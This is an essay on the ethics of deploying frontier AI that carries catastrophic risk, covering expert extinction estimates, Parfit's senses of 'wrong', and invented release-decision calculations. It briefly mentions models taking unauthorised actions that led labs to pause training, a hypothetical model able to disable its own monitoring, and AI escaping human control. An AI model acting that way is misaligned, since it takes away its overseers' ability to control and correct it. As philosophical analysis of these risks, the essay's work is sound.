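# Moral responsibility for deploying AI systems that carry shared catastrophic risks

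## What a shared catastrophic risk is and what it means to be responsible for one

Moral responsibility for deploying an AI system covers what a company owes other people when it releases a system that might do them great harm, and what blame it deserves if releasing it was wrong. The question matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies compete to release ever stronger systems, and some of their senior staff say the systems they are working towards could kill everyone. A faulty car endangers its passengers and people nearby, but a very powerful AI system that escaped human control could harm people in every country who had never used it, whichever company had built it.

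In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His warning was about future systems, and he considered current risks low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). Anthropic came to a similar judgement about the models in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. A release today may therefore be fairly safe on its own, but it also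 brings in money and experience that the company uses to build the next system, and the danger Hubinger describes would come from a later system.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity the same week that companies keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and because developers believe they are racing against less responsible rivals who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Many staff, he wrote, "desperately want to slow down". In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training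 while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, but also that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released.

### Estimates of the risk

Other people close to the technology give figures like Hubinger's, or higher ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. A note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*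 (2026) gives two of the highest figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Broader panels give lower estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert put that chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1 percent and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which is already a poor description of the systems of late 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem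 with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

Part of the disagreement concerns whether AI will soon speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that growth would become explosive. Others reject the alarm altogether, as the Pentagon did in September 2026 (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and concluded that most were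 more worried about something other than extinction (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Those researchers may still take extinction seriously, since a person can worry more about fraud or job losses and still give extinction a probability of a few percent.

Concern about catastrophic risk from AI predates the public alarm of 2026. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question named loss of control as the cause. Grace (2022) called the difference weird, and it is, because a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than the same catastrophe from any cause.

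Estimates like these can't be read as frequencies in a long run of similar cases, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Placani and Broadhead (2024), in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, describe another interpretation, on which a probability measures one person's degree of belief. Hubinger's 10 percent can only be a probability of this kind. Harford reports that Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and then conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The usual way to hold forecasters accountable is to set a deadline and see who was right, but this doesn't work when the forecast is that everyone dies. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figures are not based on any data.

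The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50 percent to nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers in 2023, when the median was 5 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably already worried about it. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, argues that the way AI Impacts frames its questions inflates the answers. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians. That is a fair reply to the criticism about wording, but the respondents still lacked evidence for their estimates.

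In a discussion on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of large claims about AI, one contributor says that AI, unlike an asteroid, is dangerous only because people build it. An executive who quotes a 10 percent risk is therefore partly forecasting what her own company will do, which bears directly on her responsibility for the risk.

Even so, the risk is not small. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a nuclear reactor.

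### Ex ante risk and the two senses of "shared"

All these figures describe ex ante risk: the chance of harm as it stands when someone makes the decision, before anyone knows how things turn out. A judgement made after the outcome is ex post. One common measure of the size of an ex ante risk is expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 10 percent as the probability and a world population of about 8.2 billion:

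0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000,000 expected deaths

The figure of 820 million deaths is a probability-weighted average, not a prediction. The estimate behind it gives a 90 percent chance that nobody dies in this way and a 10 percent chance that everybody does. The same arithmetic makes small changes in probability look large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026), who is unsure how worried to be, observes that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

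The risk is shared in two senses, since everyone is exposed to it together and several developers contribute to it. The first can be true without the second. If a town drinks from one reservoir with a single chemical plant on its bank, the townspeople share the danger but only one owner creates it. If there are four plants with different owners, each able to poison the water by itself, several owners create the danger. Frontier AI is roughly in this position. Climate change differs because no single emitter's output would do the damage. Common exposure raises the question of what the owners may impose on people who have no other water to drink. Having several contributors raises the question of how much of the total danger to attribute to each plant, given that closing one would leave three.

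### What "responsible" can mean

Placani and Broadhead begin with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification of the meanings of "responsibility". Suppose that a plant leaks and poisons the reservoir. Its owner is causally responsible if the plant's operation caused the poisoning. Deserving blame takes more than causing harm, since lightning can also cause a leak but isn't blameworthy. Someone can be liable to pay without being personally at fault, as when the law makes an employer answer for an employee's offence. Responsibility can also mean the forward-looking duties that come with a role. The plant's owner has to inspect the tanks whether or not anything ever goes wrong.

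A risk of extinction changes the balance among these kinds of responsibility. Questions about who caused a harm, who deserves blame for it and who must compensate usually arise after the harm has happened. After an extinction, nobody would be left to ask these questions or enforce compensation. Forward-looking duties would still apply beforehand, as would blame for imposing the risk at all. People can assign that blame while the outcome is still uncertain, or later if extinction has been avoided.

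Wrongness is a property of acts, while blame applies to people, so a person can act wrongly without deserving blame. If a technician opens the wrong valve because a saboteur has swapped the labels, her act is wrong, at least judged by the facts rather than by her evidence or beliefs, but she deserves no blame. A person can therefore be defended in two ways. A justification shows that the act was permissible, for example because opening the valve flooded a field but saved the town. An excuse grants that the act was wrong but removes or lessens the blame, as the swapped labels do.

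Of the reasons Marks reports, commercial incentive explains why a company builds dangerous systems, but alone it neither justifies nor excuses doing so. The belief that rivals are less responsible could serve as either a justification or an excuse. A company that uses it as a justification argues that the world is safer with that company in the race than without it, and this defence depends on whether the claim is true or at least well supported. A company that uses it as an excuse argues that competition left it little choice. A company that moves between the two can seem to have a stronger defence than either would give it.

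### Conditions for blame

According to Placani and Broadhead, most accounts set several conditions for blame. The agent must be able to understand moral reasons and act on them, must have done something wrong, and must be causally connected to the harm in some way. The agent must also have known, or been in a position to know, what the act involved, and must have had control, traditionally understood as the ability to do otherwise. Philosophers dispute the exact content of each condition and whether blame requires all of them.

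Foresight seems the easiest condition for frontier developers to meet, because their own researchers have described the danger in public. Control is harder to establish, since Marks writes that developers cannot program AI systems to behave as they would like and can only nudge them towards better behaviour. Even if a company did not control what its system did, it controlled whether to build and release it, and that earlier decision is the one to judge. *Pacing the Frontier* describes another limit on control, the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. This pressure makes restraint harder but not impossible, so it may lessen blame without removing it. As for the causal connection, before any catastrophe the company has caused only people's exposure to the risk, so a critic who blames it now must argue that exposing them was already wrong.

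Philosophers disagree about whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can meet such conditions, and some hold that only individuals bear responsibility. Placani and Broadhead think it crucial to find ways of holding corporations accountable, since some harms do not trace back to any individual acting alone. A frontier developer has ways of collecting evidence about its models, people whose job is to weigh that evidence, and a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. It can also revise its policy when someone shows that the policy was mistaken. A release may result from this whole process even if no single employee had all the information or made the final decision, and blaming only individuals would then leave part of the wrong unaccounted for. Critics already direct blame at companies, as Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race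 to recursive self-improvement* (2026) does. Recursive self-improvement means AI that can build better versions of itself, and recklessness ordinarily means knowingly running an unjustified risk. Blaming the company does not clear its directors, who may have steered the decision. It also does not show that every employee is at fault, including those who argued against the release.

### Whom experts hold responsible

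Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 risks from AI and rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public and others affected by AI received 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts placed them, along with AI users, among the most vulnerable. Several participants reasoned that developers make the design choices on which all later stages depend. One thought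 governments bear even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

The experts also thought that the responsible parties could reduce the risk. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 percent if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 12 percent if those bodies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democratic norms, a threshold far below extinction.

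Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility in these ratings as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. This definition mixes forward-looking duties with causal responsibility and leaves out whether anyone has yet done wrong, so the ratings don't assign blame. They also describe a moral hazard, in which the actors best placed to prevent a harm are not the ones who would suffer most from it. That fits discrimination or fraud better than extinction, which would kill a developer's staff and shareholders along with everyone else. Even with extinction, the developer's position is unusual because it chose the risk and stands to gain if all goes well. Nolan reports that when Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

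## Judging a deployment by the facts or by the evidence

A developer that releases a risky system without causing harm can point out afterwards that nobody was hurt. Its critics can answer that it should not have taken the risk. The two sides may agree about everything that happened, including how large the risk looked on the day of release, and still disagree about whether the company acted wrongly, partly because people use "wrong" in more than one sense. Moral philosophers have studied this problem closely, mostly with invented cases about doctors and miners.

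### Parfit's three senses of "wrong"

*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, examines three main senses of "wrong" that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished in his book *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Parfit does not explain the ordinary sense, but the article suggests reading it as "mustn't be done".

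In the magazine's example, a man takes a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement. He doesn't know that the sweet contains a deadly poison. He has saved the child's life, so his act isn't wrong relative to the facts, but it is wrong relative to his beliefs. Kindly leaving the baby to enjoy the sweet would have been wrong relative to the facts but fine relative to his beliefs. If he had read a warning on the wrapper and missed the obvious conclusion, leaving the sweet alone would also have been wrong relative to the evidence.

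A release can likewise be wrong by one of these standards but not by another. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes that a new model is safe, although her own company's tests point to a serious danger, and suppose the model is in fact harmless. Releasing it is wrong relative to the evidence but not relative to her beliefs or the facts. If she privately thinks the model may well escape control and releases it anyway, she also acts wrongly relative to her beliefs. So if a company's leaders have said that a system has a high probability of causing disaster, the company can't defend releasing it by appealing to what they believed.

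Evidence about an AI system usually supports a probability that it will cause a catastrophe, and rarely an outright belief that it is safe or dangerous. The evidence-relative question is then whether it would be wrong to release the system given that probability.

Parfit thought that people should use "wrong" in all three senses, since otherwise they "may needlessly disagree". The Philosophers' Magazine considers a simpler view, on which "wrong" has one sense but we can take different things as given when we use it: the facts, the agent's beliefs or her evidence. It finds a problem with this view, because no small set of facts settles what someone ought to do regardless of everything else. A promise, for example, is binding unless someone extracted it by force. But even if "wrong" has only one sense, it is worth asking whether a release was wrong given the facts, given the deployer's beliefs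 and given the deployer's evidence.

### The three drugs and the flooded mine

The facts and the evidence can support different answers even when the evidence isn't misleading. Frank Jackson published a case in 1991 in which this happens, and the agent knows before she acts that the answers differ.

Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out a version with numbers that Michael Zimmerman, another moral philosopher, devised. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will certainly cure him partially. Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill's evidence gives her no way to tell which is which. If she does nothing, he will be permanently incurable. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. The expected value of each option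 is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

Drug A or drug C: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

Drug B: 1 × 40 = 40

No drug: 0

Drug B is the obvious choice across a wide range of plausible values. Yet Jill can be certain that it isn't in fact the best treatment, because one of the other two drugs would cure John completely.

The miners case, which Parfit credited to Donald Regan's work of 1980, has the same structure. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010), a paper on the logic of "ought", centres on it. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the one with the miners in it, everyone lives, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns one miner. The evidence is evenly balanced,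 so blocking either shaft means five expected deaths and blocking neither means one. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that under most reasonable moral theories, including ones that don't simply add up consequences, the rescuers ought to block neither.

The rescuers also seem entitled to think that they ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and shaft B if the miners are in B. Since the miners must be in one or the other, it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which they ought not to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid the contradiction by revising the logic of "if". One could instead use Parfit's distinction and say that "ought" is fact-relative in the two conditional thoughts and evidence-relative in the decision to leave both shafts open.

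### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a company has trained a new system and must decide whether to release it to everyone, release it in a restricted form to a few closely watched customers, or hold it back. On the company's evidence, there is a 2 percent probability that the system is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its makers did not intend. The figures in this example are invented.

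| Option | Value if aligned (98%) | Value if misaligned (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −10,000 | −102 |
| Restricted release | +60 | −10 | 58.6 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sums are:

Full release: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−10,000) = 98 − 200 = −102

Restricted release: 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × (−10) = 58.8 − 0.2 = 58.6

Restricted release is easily the best option on the evidence, but releasing the system to everyone would be better if it is aligned, and holding it back would be better if it is misaligned. Like Jill, the developer can know in advance that its most sensible option is not the one a fully informed observer would recommend.

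A developer that cared only about its chance of choosing the option that is in fact best would choose full release, which has a 98 percent chance of being best, over restricted release, which has none. This is a bad way to decide because it ignores the size of the possible loss. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do in light of all the facts, but nobody would say that the driver ought to do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, the answer would change, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes from best to worst would be the same.

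With these values, full release beats restricted release only if the probability of misalignment is below about 0.4 percent. Restricted release beats holding back until that probability reaches about 86 percent. The second figure is so high because of the assumption that the restrictions work, which limits the loss from a misaligned system in restricted release to 10. If the restrictions sometimes fail, and each failure brings the full loss of 10,000, the comparison changes. At the original 2 percent probability of misalignment, holding back becomes better once the restrictions would fail to contain a misaligned system more than about 29 percent of the time. A company that recommends restricted release as a cautious middle course therefore needs evidence about its safeguards as well as its model.

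### What a figure like 10 percent describes

Once training has finished, a system presumably either has dangerous aims or does not, just as one of Jill's drugs is already the poison. If so, a developer's estimate of a 10 percent chance that the system has dangerous aims describes the developer's evidence, like the probability a person gives to heads after a coin has landed but before anyone has looked.

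If the invented system is in fact aligned, then full release was the best thing the company could have done, so it was not wrong in the fact-relative sense. A competitor that released the same system in restricted form did act wrongly in that sense, because it gave people benefits worth 60 when it could have given them 100. Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* discusses a version of Jill who throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath and happens to pull out the best one. Relative to the facts, she treated her patient correctly, though most people would still want a different doctor.

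Some probabilities, however, may belong to the world itself. On a common interpretation of quantum physics, even someone who knew everything about a radioactive atom's present state would know only its chance of decaying in the next hour. Philosophers call this objective chance. Suppose a release had a 10 percent objective chance of causing a catastrophe, but no catastrophe followed. Whether the release was wrong relative to the facts depends on which facts count. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives a standard statement of objective consequentialism, on which a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. By that standard, the eventual outcome counts, so the lucky release was right. If only the facts at the moment of release count, they include the 10 percent chance, and the release was wrong if that chance was unacceptable,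 even though it turned out well.

Objective chance probably makes up a small part of people's estimates of AI risk. Some events after a release, such as which users and attackers a system meets, may be chancy in this sense, and so may the course of a training run that hasn't begun. But when Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent, he pointed out that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a gap in knowledge. Better methods of examining a model could move an estimate of 10 percent close to 0 or 100, whereas no amount of study would do that for the atom.

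### Zimmerman's defence of the evidence

Zimmerman argues that someone trying to act well needs a single "ought", and that her evidence determines it. In one of his cases, the right treatment for John is in fact drug A, but Jill thinks it is B, and her evidence favours C. She asks a well-informed friend what she ought to do. The friend replies that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C. Jill complains that this doesn't help, since she can give only one of them. A company's board would have the same complaint if it asked its safety team whether to release a model and got a separate answer for each sense of "ought".

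According to what Zimmerman calls the Prospective View, a person ought to choose the option that is best in prospect, which Smith formulates as the one with the greatest expectable value. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on a later book by Zimmerman, explains that the probabilities in this calculation measure how confident it would be rational for the agent to be, given her evidence. They are not objective chances or the confidence she happens to feel. Zimmerman treats values the same way, so an agent who is unsure how much something matters has to weigh that uncertainty too.

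Zimmerman's main argument uses the version of the case in which drug B is the safe partial cure. He says that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would give drug B. But she knows that drug B isn't the best treatment in fact, so if "wrong" meant "not the best in fact", she would be deliberately doing something she believed to be wrong. Zimmerman concludes that "wrong" can't mean that. The argument applies directly to the developer that chooses restricted release while knowing that some other option would be better in fact.

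Smith thinks the argument proves too much, and argues this with another medical case. Harry's patient, Renee, has a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or prescribe one of two treatments. She might be cured whichever he chooses, but she might lose the use of a foot if he does nothing, or the use of a hand, which is much worse, if he prescribes either treatment. Smith values the worst possible outcome at −30 if Harry does nothing, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. Harry has no way to estimate the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague then tells him that doing nothing would not maximise expectable value. It seems that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid risking a terrible outcome. If so, he deliberately does what the Prospective View counts as wrong, and Zimmerman's argument refutes his own view. Smith concludes that an argument of this form can't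 establish any account of obligation, not that doctors should always choose the option with the mildest worst outcome.

Zimmerman changed his view in response to the objection. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now counts only evidence that the agent has actually used in forming justified degrees of confidence. Harry hasn't worked out the probabilities, so they don't yet bear on what he ought to do. The reviewer sees a serious drawback in this revision. It implies that someone who thinks harder or gathers more evidence changes her obligations, whereas most people would say that she finds out what they were. If a company ran a new test and found that its model could disable its own monitoring, we would naturally say that the company had discovered a reason not to release it. The revision also raises the problem of culpable ignorance, since it may allow a developer to reduce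 its duties by not looking for evidence.

Frontier developers are more like Harry than Jill. Jill has well-defined probabilities, while published estimates of the risk from AI vary widely and rest on little evidence. A developer without usable probabilities might look only at the worst outcome of each option. In the invented example, it would then hold the system back, because the worst outcome of doing so is 0, compared with −10 or −10,000 for the other options. Giving up a likely gain of 60 to avoid a possible loss of 10 looks too timid, but much less so if the restrictions might fail badly. On the evidence-based view, a developer should make the best bet, but the view is less helpful for identifying that bet when there is so little evidence.

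### Graham's defence of the facts

Peter Graham defends the rival view, which he calls Objectivism, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. On this view, the agent's beliefs and evidence play no part in making an act wrong. He calls his defence qualified, since it aims to show that none of the arguments against Objectivism is conclusive.

In Graham's main example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen, but the switch would in fact set off a bomb that kills twenty innocent people. Many people find it hard to believe that Chen would act wrongly by flipping it. Graham replies that she would act wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes your jacket home from a cloakroom because it is identical to his own. He also accepts that Chen would deserve blame for *not* flipping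 the switch, even though flipping it would be wrong, because as far as she knows she would be refusing to help when helping would burden no one.

If Chen can deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, even though that was right, a developer can deserve blame for a release that was right relative to the facts. On Graham's view, then, a company whose reckless release happened to avoid catastrophe may truthfully say that it did nothing wrong, yet still deserve blame. Its defenders would need a further argument to show that it was blameless.

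Objectivists still have to account for Jill, who gives a drug she knows isn't the best. Graham answers that a conscientious person's concern to avoid wrongdoing comes in degrees, as the abstract of *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* puts it. She cares more about avoiding a grave wrong than a slight one. Giving John a partial cure is slightly wrong, and killing him would be very wrong. Thomas Hurka describes the resulting rule as minimising the expected serious wrongness of one's acts. Minimising the chance of doing wrong would instead lead Jill to give drug A or C and the developer to choose full release.

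For the release decision, suppose that an option is more seriously wrong the further it falls short of the best one available. If the system is aligned, full release falls short by nothing, restricted release by 40 and holding back by 100. If it is misaligned, the figures are 10,000, 10 and 0. The expected shortfalls are:

Full release: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 200

Restricted release: 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 10 = 39.4

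Holding back: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98

Restricted release is again the best option. This must be so, because each option's expected shortfall is 98, the average value of always picking the best option, minus that option's expected value. If Graham measures the seriousness of a wrong in this way, his conscientious developer always does what Zimmerman's would. The two developers could choose differently if causing harm were a more serious wrong than failing to provide a benefit of the same size, and Zimmerman did not build the same difference into his values.

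Critics also object that nobody can use objectivism, since nobody knows all the facts. Graham responds by comparing the fact-based view with a theory of what makes someone's life go well. A selfish person might come to believe that only pleasure and pain matter to her welfare. That is a theory about facts, but she can still act on it by combining it with an ordinary method of deciding under uncertainty. A conscientious person can do the same with a fact-based moral theory. Graham suggests that if it is fair to add logic to a moral theory in order to apply it, it is also fair to add a theory of rational decision.

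Ordinary advice appears to favour the facts too. If the rescuers at the mine say that they ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows where the miners are says "No, you ought to block shaft A", she seems to be contradicting them. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that she can't be talking about what the rescuers' evidence supports, because they were already right about that. Similarly, an outside tester who has found a hidden danger in a model will tell the developer that it ought not to release the model, whatever the developer's own evidence shows. But Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are and only understands the flow of the water better than the rescuers do. She can also properly correct them, though her advice matches neither what an all-knowing observer would say nor what the rescuers' original evidence supported. Advice is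 therefore a problem for the view that what people ought to do depends on their present evidence, but it doesn't clearly support the view that it depends on all the facts. It may show only that people judge a decision by the best information they have at the time.

The most direct reply to Graham is that his account makes a conscientious Jill sound very odd. She would have to think, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts it, "I know this is wrong, but ..." while handing over a harmless drug. A developer that announced a careful restricted release as a minor wrong would sound just as odd. But the same review allows that someone who can't identify a permissible option might knowingly choose a small wrong for fear of a greater one, so the oddness doesn't refute Graham's account.

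*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post responding to Graham, argues that the two sides may not disagree about much. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how things really go, as Graham thinks, and sensibly decides what to do based on her evidence, as his opponents think. The post adds that avoiding wrongdoing is a poor goal, because a person could achieve it by making herself incapable of doing better. Suppose the invented developer fires the engineers who could have run a restricted release. It must now choose between full release and holding back, and on the evidence it ought to hold back. It does nothing wrong in holding back, but that option has an expected value of 0, whereas the restricted release had an expected value of 58.6. A company that cared about the people affected would not want to be in that position.

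The evidence-based standard is more useful for judging a release before anyone knows the outcome, because nobody can yet apply the fact-based standard with any confidence. Most of Graham's case still holds. The facts explain why a developer should look for evidence, and why it should regret a careful release that goes badly. But when critics say in advance that a company is wrong to release a system, they mean that the company shouldn't take the chance given the evidence, unless they claim to know that the system will turn out to be dangerous. Even on Graham's view, they could make much the same criticism by saying that the company would be blameworthy for releasing it.

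### The Trinity test

The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, seemed to carry a small risk to everyone. Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, were not entirely sure that the explosion wouldn't start an uncontrolled reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. The consensus was that it probably wouldn't, but because so much was at stake, three of them studied the question more closely. Their report concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but its last sentence mentioned the complexity of the argument and the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", and called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test, known as Trinity. According to Häggström, we now know that it couldn't have ignited the atmosphere.

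Häggström's citation dates the report to 1946, the year after the test. The report's closing caveat is therefore good evidence that the physicists' argument still had gaps, but weaker evidence of what information the people in charge had in July 1945.

If we judge by the facts, danger to the atmosphere did not make the test wrong, because there was none. One could still object to the test for other reasons, such as the fallout or the bomb's purpose. There was also never an objective chance of ignition. Any probability the physicists gave it described their incomplete knowledge of how air behaves at very high temperatures.

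Judging the decision by the evidence is harder, and the fact that the air did not catch fire has no bearing on it. The verdict depends on how unlikely ignition was, what the test was expected to achieve, and what else the project could have done. "Very unlikely" is not precise enough. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a probability of one in a million would have meant about 2,300 expected deaths, and one in a billion would have meant two or three. The project could also have done more work and tested later, though a delay in wartime would have done harm too. Going ahead was probably wrong on the evidence if the extra work would have been quick and likely to settle the matter, but it could have been reasonable if the remaining doubt was of the kind that attaches to any complicated calculation.

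On Graham's view, the risk of ignition did not make the test wrong, but those who ordered it might still deserve blame if they took the remaining doubt too lightly. The two philosophers would therefore describe the decision differently, but both would need to know much the same about the evidence available in July 1945 before criticising anyone for it.

Häggström draws a parallel with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The company released the model, and no catastrophe followed. In both cases the people in charge went ahead on a reassuring judgement they knew was incomplete.

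The parallel with nuclear testing is weaker after the event. Physicists came to understand why the atmosphere could not have ignited, but a model's harmless record doesn't provide that kind of explanation. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, or it may never have met the conditions in which it would cause one. The record is also limited evidence about later systems. The air was the same at every nuclear test, whereas a more capable model is a different system, and its developer needs new evidence about it.

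## Which evidence counts and when ignorance excuses

To apply an evidence-based standard to a release, we first have to decide whose evidence to use. Jill, the doctor choosing among three drugs, has all her evidence herself, but a frontier developer's evidence is spread among different people. A tester may have seen something that the chief executive hasn't heard about, and both may lack a fact that two more weeks of testing would have revealed. Outside specialists know less about the particular model but may know more about how models of its kind go wrong.

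### One release and four bodies of evidence

The invented company from the previous section faces the same choice. Full release is worth +100 if the system is aligned and −10,000 if it is misaligned. Restricted release is worth +60 or −10, and holding back is worth 0 either way. Suppose the executives sincerely believe there is no risk. The company's test records, which they haven't read, support a 2 percent probability of misalignment. The company also skipped a further test to meet its launch date. That test would have shown the system pursuing aims of its own and raised the probability to 90 percent. Outside experts, who have seen only what the company publishes, put the probability at 0.3 percent.

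| Evidence used | Probability of misalignment | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' beliefs | 0% | 100 | 60 | 0 | Full release |
| Company's records | 2% | −102 | 58.6 | 0 | Restricted release |
| Records plus the skipped test | 90% | −8,990 | −3 | 0 | Holding back |
| Outside experts' knowledge | 0.3% | 69.7 | 59.8 | 0 | Full release |

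Releasing the system to everyone is the company's best option according to its executives and the outside experts. But based on the company's own records, it should restrict the release, and if the result of the skipped test is also counted, it should not release the system at all.

The company's records are a better standard for judging it than its executives' beliefs, since a belief can be both sincere and careless. The company paid people to collect that evidence for use in its decisions, so it can't disclaim a finding because nobody reported it to the executives. Since a developer stores far more logs than anyone could read, a sensible limit is to count only what a competent procedure would have brought to the people making the decision.

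Expert opinion matters most when outside experts know more than the company, for instance when researchers have published a flaw in a test it relies on. A company that knows more than the experts can't use their lack of concern as a defence, especially if they are unconcerned because it withheld its records.

Whether to count evidence that the company could have obtained is a harder question. With enough testing, the company could have discovered almost anything, so counting everything discoverable would turn the evidence-relative standard into the fact-relative one.

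### Reasonable foreseeability and the duty to test

A common way to decide when ignorance excuses a company is to ask what it could reasonably have foreseen. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that people who develop AI are responsible for its reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not they foresaw them. The paper is about civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, but the principle is more general. In one of its examples, a machine kills a random person if someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who triggers the machine without having heard of it isn't morally liable for the death, but someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to recognise what will probably happen.

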